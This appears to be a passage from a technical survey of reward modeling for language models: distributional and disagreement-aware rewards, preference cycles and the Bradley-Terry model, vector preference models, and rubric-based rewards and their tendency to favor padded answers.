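On the helpfulness pairs, these figures imply that the model was right on only about 64% of the pairs it discarded, so it does identify many of its doubtful decisions. On PPE's questions with known answers, the average gain was 2.8 points. But a scalar reward model can also abstain, by discarding pairs with close scores. If all distributions were equally wide, both rules would discard the same pairs. Wang and colleagues don't compare the two rules, so the gain doesn't show that a distribution is necessary.

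Often the system has to choose a response. In those cases, they rank responses by a lower confidence bound, the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations. Of the two responses at the start, the unanimous one keeps its score of 2 and the divisive one drops to 1.2. This rule beat ranking by the mean in every test, but by only 0.06 to 0.38 points. On PPE with 32 candidates, accuracy rose from 57.64% to 57.80%.

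Ordinary accuracy improved somewhat more. The diffusion model averages 66.2 over six benchmark scores. ArmoRM, which has the same encoder and attribute data, averages 62.3, and FsfairX with its original score head averages 64.3. More than half of the lead over ArmoRM comes from RMB, and ArmoRM is slightly ahead on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model of similar size trained on other data, averages 76.9, so better training data can matter far more than the type of score head.

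The settings that rank responses most accurately probably distort the distribution the model was built to represent, which makes its samples harder to interpret. The model uses guidance, which exaggerates the influence of the text on each denoising step. A guidance strength of 1 follows the distribution that the head learned and gives an accuracy of 57.6 on RewardBench 2. The default strength of 7 departs from that distribution but gives 65.6. Using more, smaller denoising steps should normally make the samples follow the learned distribution more closely, but going from 10 steps to 50 lowers accuracy from 65.6 to 51.3.

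Sampling also adds noise. With one sample instead of 32, accuracy on RewardBench 2 falls to 56.5. Much of the benefit that Wang and colleagues attribute to drawing more samples therefore comes from removing randomness that a scalar head would not have introduced. Scoring a response takes 64 milliseconds instead of 39, a modest increase.

A policy trained on the diffusion model's scores reached 74.8 on MT-Bench, compared with 73.6 for one trained on FsfairX's scores and 71.5 for one trained on ArmoRM's. But the researchers averaged all 32 samples and all 19 attributes into one number for this experiment, so the policy received no information about disagreement. The small improvement must therefore come from a better average.

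### Choosing responses that fewer people dislike

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, use disagreement at the moment a system chooses among several candidate responses. They leave the language model unchanged and replace the average rating of each candidate with

V = −(1/β) · log(average of e^(−βR))

where R stands for the individual ratings and β sets how heavily low ratings count. With β = 1, the response rated 2, 2, 2, 2 has a value of 2, and the one rated 0, 0, 4, 4 has a value of 0.68. With β = 0.1, the divisive response has a value of 1.80, close to its average. Another version, DARC-ε, takes all the candidates whose value is within a small distance ε of the best and picks the one with the least disagreement.

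Choosing β means judging whose opinion matters. At β = 1, a response that everyone rates 1 beats the divisive one, even though its average rating is half as high. That may be right for medical advice, where a bad answer can do harm. It is harder to justify for a poem, because half the readers would lose a response they love.

Zou and colleagues tested DARC with human ratings on MT-Bench. The average rating rose from 7.56, for candidates chosen by their average score, to 8.08 with DARC-ε, and the typical standard deviation between raters fell from 0.67 to 0.55. They also divided the prompts into five groups by how much raters had disagreed about the original choice:

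| Disagreement about the original choice | Average gain in rating | Better / same / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.13 | 11 / 80 / 9 |
| Second fifth | 0.24 | 17 / 71 / 12 |
| Middle fifth | 0.45 | 34 / 55 / 11 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.76 | 42 / 50 / 8 |
| Highest fifth | 1.04 | 51 / 45 / 4 |

Avoiding disagreement can raise the average rating because the original method picks the response with the highest estimated average, and that estimate is less reliable for divisive responses. With four raters, the standard error of the average is 1 point if their ratings have a standard deviation of 2, and 0.25 if the standard deviation is 0.5. The candidate with the highest estimate is often one that happened to get generous raters. The gain isn't universal. When the candidates came from a policy trained with rDPO, a method designed for unreliable comparisons, DARC-ε lowered disagreement from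 0.69 to 0.58 but left the average rating almost unchanged (8.17 before, 8.15 after).

Few developers can collect several human ratings for every candidate, so Zou and colleagues also tried an automatic substitute. They reworded each response several times, scored each version with a reward model and used the standard deviation of the scores. This added only 1.5% to 3.2% to the total response time. Of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement, the substitute identified 64, compared with 20 expected by chance. Its Spearman correlation with human disagreement was 0.65, or 0.41 after controlling for response length and average score. Kendall's tau was only 0.31, which would normally correspond to a Spearman correlation of about 0.46, so the true relation may be weaker than 0.65 suggests. Some mismatches occurred because the reward model's scores changed with wording that people didn't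 mind. Others occurred because people disagreed about whether an answer was valid or complete, which rewording does not reveal.

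## Preference cycles: when no single score can fit the judgments

Any single score puts the responses to a prompt in order from best to worst, but some sets of judgments have no such order. Dong and colleagues give an example with three responses. A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. This is a preference cycle, and no three scores can reproduce it, because the differences between scores cancel around a loop:

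(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0

Suppose response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each of these win rates requires a score difference of log 2, so the three differences would add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But score differences around a cycle must add up to zero, so no set of scores can match all three win rates.

The best compromise gives A, B and C the same score. Each has an average win rate of one half, and Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by average win rate. The scores then predict a 50% chance for every pair, which costs

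⅔ · log(⅔ / ½) + ⅓ · log(⅓ / ½) ≈ 0.057

nats (units of natural-log loss) per comparison of distinct responses. An evaluator that knew the exact win rates would still have a loss of 0.637, because people don't always choose the same way, so the cycle adds about 9%. But the scores have become useless for predicting choices among these three responses.

Preferences pooled across raters can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks the responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, known since the 18th century. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so if the raters are consistent and the three majorities are equal, each majority can be at most two-thirds.

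The fitted scores also depend on which pairs people compared, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If the data contains only A against B and B against C, scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 fit it perfectly. They predict that A beats C 80% of the time, but A loses to C two times in three. A policy trained on these scores learns to write A, whereas a different choice of pairs would have favored B or C.

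A scalar score can fail to fit the judgments even when they contain no cycle. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats C 69% of the time. If A actually beats C only 60% of the time, the scores can rank the three responses correctly but can't reproduce all three win rates.

### What the encoder drops and what the score can't fit

Dong and colleagues separate two reasons why a reward model's loss is higher than it has to be. An encoder that gives two responses the same vector forces them to have the same score. For a pair of responses, let p be the real win rate, p̃ the average win rate over all pairs that look the same to the encoder, and q the win rate that the scores predict. Then

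excess loss = average KL(p ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ q)

where KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The first term is the embedding loss, the cost of distinctions that the encoder drops. The second is the agreement cost, which comes from distinctions that the encoder keeps but the scores fail to match.

In their example, each response has two yes-or-no features: A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (1, 1). An encoder that keeps only the first feature can't tell A from C. B loses to A two times in three and beats C two times in three, so its win rate against the merged pair is one half. These are the costs with the best possible scores, in nats per comparison of distinct responses:

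| Encoder keeps | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

A richer encoder lowers the embedding loss because it averages over fewer dissimilar pairs. It can also raise the error from fitting a single score to the judgments, because averaging no longer hides some preference cycles. That error need not rise if the new distinctions fit a consistent order.

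Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) · P

Here e is the average squared difference between p and p̃. P is the weighted probability that three random responses form a cycle in which every link has a win rate of at least ½ + δ, and ℓ = log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). The weights reduce the influence of very lopsided win rates. In the example with both features, the bound is 0.012 nats and the true excess is 0.038. (Both figures are lower than 0.057-based ones would be because random pairs here include a response paired with itself.)

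The argument for a tradeoff depends on the assumption that each larger encoder keeps every distinction the smaller ones made. Under that assumption, as the encoders get larger, e can't rise and a lower bound on P can't fall, though P itself may still fall.

The bound also requires that the scores never predict a more lopsided result than p̃ for any pair. Ordinary Bradley–Terry scores can violate this condition, though Dong and colleagues call it mild. Suppose A and B tie, A beats C 90% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time. The condition requires equal scores for A and B, but the best fit scores A higher because it beats C more often.

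Their experiments use synthetic raters and three real datasets: joke ratings (Jester), sushi rankings, and human votes on chatbot responses (MT-Bench). For the real data, a pretrained sentence encoder supplied the vectors. They grouped items that looked the same at a given number of dimensions and fitted one score per group. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number.

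The best possible scores can't produce that last result if larger encoders keep all earlier distinctions, as they do by construction in the synthetic experiment. The score head can always give two newly distinguished responses the same score as before, so the lowest achievable total never rises. Incomplete fitting is a more likely cause, since more groups mean more scores to fit and the gradient descent used shrinking steps. Dong and colleagues found similar curves for DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons, but they kept the policy fixed rather than refitting it for each encoder.

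The experiments also differ greatly from production reward models because they use preferences over jokes and sushi, not answers to prompts, and none trains a large language model as the encoder. An encoder with thousands of continuous entries rarely gives two different responses exactly the same vector, so its embedding loss, as defined here, would be close to zero. In practice, the limit is more often a simple score head that can't use everything in the vector, whereas the theory allows the head to be any function.

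Training the encoder and the scores together doesn't guarantee a good balance either. In a synthetic test, Dong and colleagues alternated ten times between fitting the scores and shifting the data toward high-scoring responses. The embedding loss and the total excess loss grew, while the agreement cost rose at some encoder sizes and fell at others.

### Replacing the score with a vector

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that can represent cycles. In its smallest version, each response gets two numbers, x and y, and the preference for A over B is

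s(A over B) = x_A · y_B − y_A · x_B

The sigmoid of s gives the probability that A wins. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of s, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two win probabilities add up to 1. If y is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to x_A − x_B, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

Now place the three responses at equal distances around a circle:

| Response | x | y |
|---|---|---|
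| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.866 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.866 |

The three preferences are

s(A over B) = 1 · 0.866 − 0 · (−0.5) = 0.866

s(B over C) = (−0.5) · (−0.866) − 0.866 · (−0.5) = 0.866

s(C over A) = (−0.5) · 0 − (−0.866) · 1 = 0.866

Each response beats the next with a probability of about 70%, which corresponds to a preference score of 0.866. Multiplying the scores by about 0.8 lowers this to log 2, which corresponds to a probability of two in three. The model includes such a multiplier, and a small network sets it based on the prompt, much as ArmoRM's gate sets its weights.

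On this circle, a response beats everything up to half a turn ahead of it. Responses that all lie within half a circle therefore have an ordinary order, so a cycle must spread over more than half the circle. Two numbers per response are not enough if a fourth response, D, beats all three members of a cycle, because A, B and C would all have to lie in the half circle ahead of D, where they can't form a cycle. With four numbers, one pair can represent the cycle and the other an ordinary score that puts D first. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which models the ordered and cyclic parts of preferences separately, associates cycles with more than two dimensions, but two are enough for A, B and C alone.

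The vectors also take little computation because the encoder processes each response only once. A model that processes two responses together can represent cycles too, but comparing every pair among 32 responses takes 496 runs, or 992 if each pair is run in both orders to cancel the effect of order.

Zhang and colleagues trained scalar and vector models on the same comparisons. The vector model raised average RewardBench accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter encoder, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. These gains are weak evidence about how well the vector model handles cycles, because each test item compares only two responses and a cycle needs at least three. Other differences between the models, such as the vector model's extra outputs or a loss setting tuned for it, could explain the gains.

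In a separate test on four small datasets that did contain cycles, the vector model predicted 100% of the choices, compared with 50% to 63% for the scalar model. A scalar score can predict at most 67%, because any strict order gets at most two of the three preferences in a cycle right.

However, Zhang and colleagues constructed these cycles by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The results show that the model can learn cycles, but they don't show that people produce cycles when they judge overall quality. The test pairs also came from the same dataset as the training pairs, though the pairs themselves were different.

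The vector model was less convincing as a guide for training a policy. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to favor responses with a high average preference over its other responses. After three rounds with the 8-billion-parameter evaluators, these were the results:

| | Scalar model | Vector model |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 38.6% | 41.5% |
| Win rate adjusted for length | 40.4% | 39.0% |
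| Average length in tokens | 1,969 | 3,249 |
| MT-Bench | 8.26 | 7.54 |

The vector model raised the plain win rate, but the responses became much longer and the other two measures fell.

### Using the parts of the vector in training

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that averaging the preferences into one number too early wastes the vector. Their method gives each response six numbers, arranged in three pairs, and works as follows:

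1. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. For each pair of numbers, the method averages a response's preference over the other seven responses.
3. It subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, separately for each pair.
4. It multiplies the three results by weights that depend on the prompt and adds them up.

The total determines how much training raises or lowers the response's probability. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, does the same with one scalar score. The separate rescaling in the third step prevents one pair from dominating just because its numbers vary more, but it can also magnify noise because it gives a tiny spread the same standard deviation as a large one.

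A monitor checks whether one pair's share of the variation has grown since the start of training. If the overall change is too large, the monitor reduces that pair's weight and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The policy still receives only one number per response. If a group contains one each of A, B and C from the example, each response beats one of the others and loses to the other, so all three totals are zero, which has the same effect as giving them equal scalar scores.

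The vector matters when the policy favors one response. Suppose six of the eight responses are A, with one B and one C. Before rescaling, C's average preference is 0.62, A's is 0 and B's is −0.62, so training moves the policy toward C. Once C is common, B becomes the best response, and then A. The policy could therefore cycle among the three responses, which a fixed scalar score would not cause.

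Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both methods. The evaluators had 8 billion parameters and learned from the same comparisons. After three passes through the training prompts, the results were:

| | GRPO with a scalar model | General preference reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Plain win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 40.5% | 48.3% |
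| Average length in tokens | 1,893 | 1,600 |
| MT-Bench | 7.69 | 8.33 |
| WildBench | 35.4 | 38.0 |

The improvement is large, and unlike in the earlier experiment, the responses became shorter. But the comparison favors the new method, because the scalar version had already declined from its peak by the third pass. A language model judged the responses, and all the main results come from one starting policy and one set of training comparisons.

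The ability to represent cycles probably explains little of the gain. The length-adjusted win rate was 44.2% with a single pair of numbers, which is enough to represent a cycle, and 56.5% with three pairs. Rescaling all pairs together lowered the win rate by about 4 points and made responses longer again. Removing the monitor lowered it by 3.7 points after three passes and 8.7 after five. These results support keeping several dimensions separate during training, whether or not preferences form cycles.

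Umer and colleagues also prove that their total can reject a policy that improves on one dimension and gets worse on the others. They assume that the weighted losses exceed the weighted gain. A scalar reward built from the same weighted sum would reject that policy too, so the proof doesn't show an advantage over every scalar reward.

### How often cycles occur

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, argue that reward models can't fully capture human preferences because cycles are almost unavoidable. They prove that, with at least three raters and n responses,

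P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Dong and colleagues attribute this growth to the number of annotators, but the theorem is about responses.

One cycle somewhere is a low bar. If three raters each pick one of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, they produce a cycle 12 times in 216, or 5.6% of the time. That rate doesn't change when there are more responses, but the number of triples grows quickly:

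| Responses | Triples | Expected cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 120 | 6.7 |
| 32 | 4,960 | 276 |

With 32 responses, at least one cycle is nearly certain even though about 94% of triples have a consistent order. Liu and colleagues got a similar figure by randomly drawing the shares of raters who hold each of the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6% of these mixes were cyclic.

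The theorem also covers raters who tend to agree. In this case, each response has a weight λ, and a rater builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time with probabilities proportional to their weights. A rater then places A above B with probability λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B). This is the Bradley–Terry model with a score of log λ, so a scalar reward fits the whole population perfectly. The cycles come from asking only a few raters. With enough raters and unequal weights, the majorities follow the weights and the cycles disappear. The theorem therefore shows that small panels often produce cycles by chance, not that the population's preferences contain them.

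Populations can still have real cycles, as in the Condorcet paradox. For these, Liu and colleagues favor Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to do as well as possible against its strongest opponent. In the balanced cycle, the best policy produces A, B and C a third of the time each, so every rater sometimes gets their favorite response.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why training on human feedback works so well even though it violates basic principles of voting theory. One such principle is that a response that a majority prefers to every alternative should rank first. According to Dong and colleagues, Xiao's team shows that training does satisfy this principle when only one person labels each pair.

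The earlier Borda example shows why the number of labels matters. Training on everyone's votes put B first, although 60% of raters ranked the responses A, B, C. If each pair has only one label, and that label matches the majority, the order A, B, C fits every label, so training can recover it. But a single label can also go against the majority. When the majorities form a cycle, no order can agree with all of them, so this result doesn't answer the objection about cycles.

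Whether a cycle does harm also depends on the goal. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* analyzes how useful a trained model is to its users on average. It finds that training can come close to the best possible average when the comparisons cover the same kinds of responses that the starting model writes. Otherwise some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Suppose the three raters in the Condorcet paradox value their first choice at 2, their second at 1 and their last at 0. Each response then has an average value of 1, so a model that always writes A achieves the best possible average, even though one rater always gets their last choice.

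Researchers have also looked for cycles in the choices of language models acting as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested whether such judges choose consistently among long answers to questions. These tests measure how often one judge contradicts itself, so they don't show how often the preferences of a group of people form cycles.

Random inconsistency may not explain all such contradictions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) compared models' repeated choices with what a single ranking plus random noise would produce. The choices differed significantly from that pattern for every combination of model and dataset. In one set of moral dilemmas, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather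 than the athlete. Judgments of response quality may be more orderly than these moral choices.

Much of the available data on human preferences can't reveal cycles. A cycle requires comparisons among at least three responses to the same prompt, and HelpSteer2 has only two per prompt. Jahan and colleagues' collection contains 1.3 million human preferences, but its largest source derives them from vote totals on Reddit and Stack Exchange. Vote totals are numbers, so they always put the answers to a question in a consistent order, even if the voters' pairwise preferences would have formed a cycle.

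If cycles in people's preferences are about as common as those in the random-ranking calculation, they add little to a reward model's average loss. If one triple in 20 formed a cycle as strong as the one in the opening example, the extra loss would be roughly 0.003 nats per comparison. The extra loss could still be larger on particular prompts, such as questions of taste or politics, where raters are most likely to be divided.

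Developers of scalar reward models can also remove cycles before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that treats them as inconsistent labels and corrects or down-weights comparisons that contradict a trusted reward model. The resulting scalar models lead several of the benchmarks discussed earlier, so ignoring cycles evidently doesn't prevent good results there. But those benchmarks mostly test whether an evaluator can separate good responses from bad ones, a task with a clear order. When a cycle reflects a real division among raters, this cleaning removes the evidence of it from the training data.

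## Rubric scores: many criteria, one total

The easiest way to score a response today is to ask a language model for a rating, for instance from 0 to 10. The developer needs no human ratings or comparisons. But a 0-to-10 scale has only eleven values, and models use few of them.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested such ratings on 5,000 prompts, each with a response that GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected. Twelve judge models rated every response ten times on a scale from 1 to 5 and ten times on a scale from 1 to 10. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and some did so only 40% to 50% of the time. The ratings also clustered near the top. On the ten-point scale, two judges gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8.

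Crowded scores produce ties. On the five-point scale, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 rated the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so 42.5% were ties. The ten-point scale reduced ties to 27.1%.

### Reading more than the printed number

Before a model writes its rating, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the printed number discards nearly all of this. Girrbach and colleagues tried three scores that keep more of it:

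- a probability-weighted rating, which multiplies each number on the scale by its probability and adds up the results
- the probability of "yes" when the prompt asks whether the response is good
- a linear probe, which reads a score from the judge's internal vector at the point where the rating would come

Suppose a judge gives one response an 8 with 60% probability and a 9 with 40%, and another response an 8 with 60% and a 7 with 40%. The most likely rating is 8 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 8.4 and 7.6. The probe works like the score head of a reward model. It learns from responses labelled good or bad, while the judge stays frozen.

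This table gives the average accuracy on ten sets of response pairs, with ties between written ratings broken at random:

| Judge | Written rating, 1–10 | Weighted rating | Probability of "yes" | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |

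Weighting raised accuracy by four to six points for three of these judges but lowered it by ten for Qwen3. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the drop to badly calibrated probabilities. A simpler cause seems likely. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so a judge about to write 10 puts its probability on "1", and the best responses get the lowest scores. Weighting lowered the accuracy of all three Qwen models in the study.

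Finer scores are especially useful for picking the best of many responses, where ties must be broken at random. When the judges ranked 22 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, weighting raised the Spearman correlation between Llama's ranking and GPT-5 Mini's from 0.30 to 0.45.

A weighted rating is an average, so it hides how certain the judge was. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James et al., 2026) combines the full distributions from several judges before computing a score. This improves agreement with the reference ratings, but the output is still one number.

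Recalibration has a similar limit. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, use a small set of human ratings to adjust a judge's scores so that their distribution matches that of human scores. This corrects the level and spread but, like any rescaling, can't recover what the scores leave out. A developer who sees a 7.6 instead of an 8 still can't tell from the number what is wrong with the response.

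### Criteria written for each prompt

A rubric defines what the score should reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which call for one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which call for a grade on each of several dimensions, and atomic rubrics, which require a yes-or-no answer for each small requirement. In these terms, ADEM's rating was holistic and USR's five qualities were analytic.

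Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used atomic rubrics to train language models. For each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, a language model wrote a list of criteria, 7.5 on average, with a reference answer in view. During training, a judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is

r = Σwₖhₖ / Σwₖ

where hₖ is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wₖ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. Pitfalls have a weight of 0.9, and a response earns it by avoiding the mistake. The judge never sees the reference, but the rubric contains much of its content, so the score is not truly reference-free.

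One of their rubrics belongs to a question about a patient with severe acidosis. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours, and the reference answer recommends about 150 units (milliequivalents). Take two invented answers. The short one recommends 150 units and explains that correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The padded one works through the whole calculation and discusses every value, but recommends 500 units:

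| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | No | Yes |
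| Total | 5.3 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 | 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81 |

The answer with the dangerous dose gets a much higher total. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking, as with USR's qualities, but the dose criterion would need a weight above 2.7, nearly three times that of any other criterion, and even more in a longer rubric.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubric rewards, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and tested it on HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Their best-known result is a gain of up to 31% over training on a direct rating from 1 to 10. This gain comes from a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and then gives one rating from 1 to 10, not from the weighted sum. The weighted sum also improved on the untrained model, but they note that fixed sums "can be brittle."

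A further experiment, on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference. In all three rubric rows, the judge gave one overall rating:

| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Prompt and response only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
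| A rubric written by a model with a reference | 35.9% |

Rubrics worked about as well as reference answers, even when the rubric writers had no reference answers to consult. HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, which favors models trained on rubrics. That advantage can't explain the smaller gain, up to 7%, on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

### Training on the total

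Rewarding a policy with a weighted sum encourages padded answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) examines the effects of this padding in Qwen3-4B, trained on medical prompts whose rubrics mostly had 20 to 30 criteria. The researchers scored the trained model's HealthBench answers for coverage and appropriateness. The coverage score uses detailed criteria for each case, like those in training. The appropriateness score uses physician-written criteria that were absent from training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

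Appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 training steps and to 23.8 by the end. With the researchers' own method, which groups the criteria, it ended at 35.3. These figures come from runs on 300 prompts that tracked the decline. The main experiment used 3,140 prompts for appropriateness and compared more rewards:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
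|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall rating from the same rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups (the proposed method) | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
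| Everything in one rewritten group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Answers grew to about four times their original length when the model was trained on the weighted sum, and to about three times with the proposed method. When the whole prompt was "My baby has a fever," the model trained on the sum wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Length alone doesn't explain the decline, because answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate.

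The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and rescored them with the weighted sum, on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, a smaller change than a harmless paraphrase produced.

### Grouping the criteria

The proposed method sorts each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, ordering tests and deciding what to do next. A group counts only if the response meets every criterion in it:

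group verdict = h₁ · h₂ · … · hₙ

A language model rewrites each group of criteria as a short description and adds a failure clause, for instance that the response fails if it delays urgent care. The judge then gives one verdict per group. The reward is the weighted average of these verdicts, where each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

If a group of criteria scores only when all of them are met, the value of meeting one depends on how often the policy meets the others. Suppose three equal criteria together carry half of the total weight. Under a plain sum, meeting one always adds about 0.17. In a group, if the policy independently meets each of the other two 90% of the time, meeting the third adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.41, on average. If it meets each of them only 20% of the time, meeting the third adds 0.02. The policy therefore gains little from meeting the easy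 criteria in a group unless it also meets the difficult ones.

The total still adds the group scores together, however. If we divide the acidosis rubric into a treatment group (the first three criteria, with a total weight of 2.6) and a calculation group (the other four, 2.7), the short answer passes only the treatment group and gets 0.49, while the padded answer passes only the calculation group and gets 0.51. The padded answer's lead shrinks from 0.32 to 0.02, but it still scores higher despite its dangerous dose. Putting all seven criteria in one group would give both answers 0, leaving no difference in reward to learn from. In the experiment with a single group, all responses to the same prompt received identical rewards in about two-thirds of the sets.

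The results support the criticism of the weighted sum more strongly than they support the proposed groups. In medicine, a judge that read the original rubric and gave one overall rating did just as well without any grouping. But in science, the rewritten groups recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, compared with at most 3.2 for the other methods.

In the medical experiment, every policy trained on a rubric reward without a penalty for moving away from the starting model also scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. Fine-tuning on existing responses, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and kept coverage at 35.1. Much of this result may be due to the models that wrote those responses. But picking the best of six responses optimizes the score far less than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning do, so over-optimization is less likely.

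The size of the decline depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the figures above, agrees with physicians almost as well as they agree with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on HealthBench's measure). With a judge related to the one used in training, the fall was 8 points instead of 28. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 66% of the decided pairs, and GPT-5.6 Luna chose it in 94%. The effect also varies by subject. On a common set of criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

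### Balancing the dimensions

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) sorts the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. As training raised the total score, scores on the criteria for conciseness steadily fell. A dimension with many heavily weighted criteria dominates the sum, so a policy can raise its total by neglecting a dimension with few.

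Trying to fix this by giving every dimension the same weight made results worse. Over the last third of training, the average score on Arena-Hard v2 was 64.8 with a plain average of the dimensions, compared with 67.4 with the original total. One reason is that some dimensions vary more than others. A dimension with a single criterion scores either 0 or 1, while one with ten criteria may vary only between 0.6 and 0.7, so the single criterion determines most comparisons.

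*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes the same problem for individual criteria with graded scores. Even if a judge always distinguishes met from unmet criteria, the gap between their scores may be wide for one criterion and narrow for another, so criteria with equal weights can affect the total by different amounts. Yes-or-no verdicts avoid this but bring back ties.

Xia and colleagues therefore rescale each dimension separately before averaging, as Umer and colleagues did with their pairs of numbers, so that each dimension counts equally. This raised the Arena-Hard average to 72.5. The gain on HealthBench was smaller (53.8 to 55.7), as expected, because the medical rubrics were already better balanced. Answers still grew longer, but more slowly. Between steps 400 and 600, their average length rose from 3,279 to 4,496, compared with 3,744 to 5,180 under the original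 total.

Balancing can't restore a quality that the rubric omits. To try to capture such qualities, Xia and colleagues add a scalar reward model from the Skywork series, trained on pairwise comparisons. They predict its score from the rubric dimensions and keep only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If the reward model scores a response higher than predicted, the difference may reflect a quality missing from the rubric. Adding this difference raised the Arena-Hard average to 79.6.

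But the scalar reward model reached 77.1 on its own, almost ten points above the plain rubric total. Arena-Hard measures which answer a judge prefers in ordinary chat, and that suits a model trained on preferences. Even so, a score that is easier to interpret is not necessarily a better reward. The remainder also doesn't correspond to a named criterion, so a developer who adds it can no longer say exactly what the total rewards.

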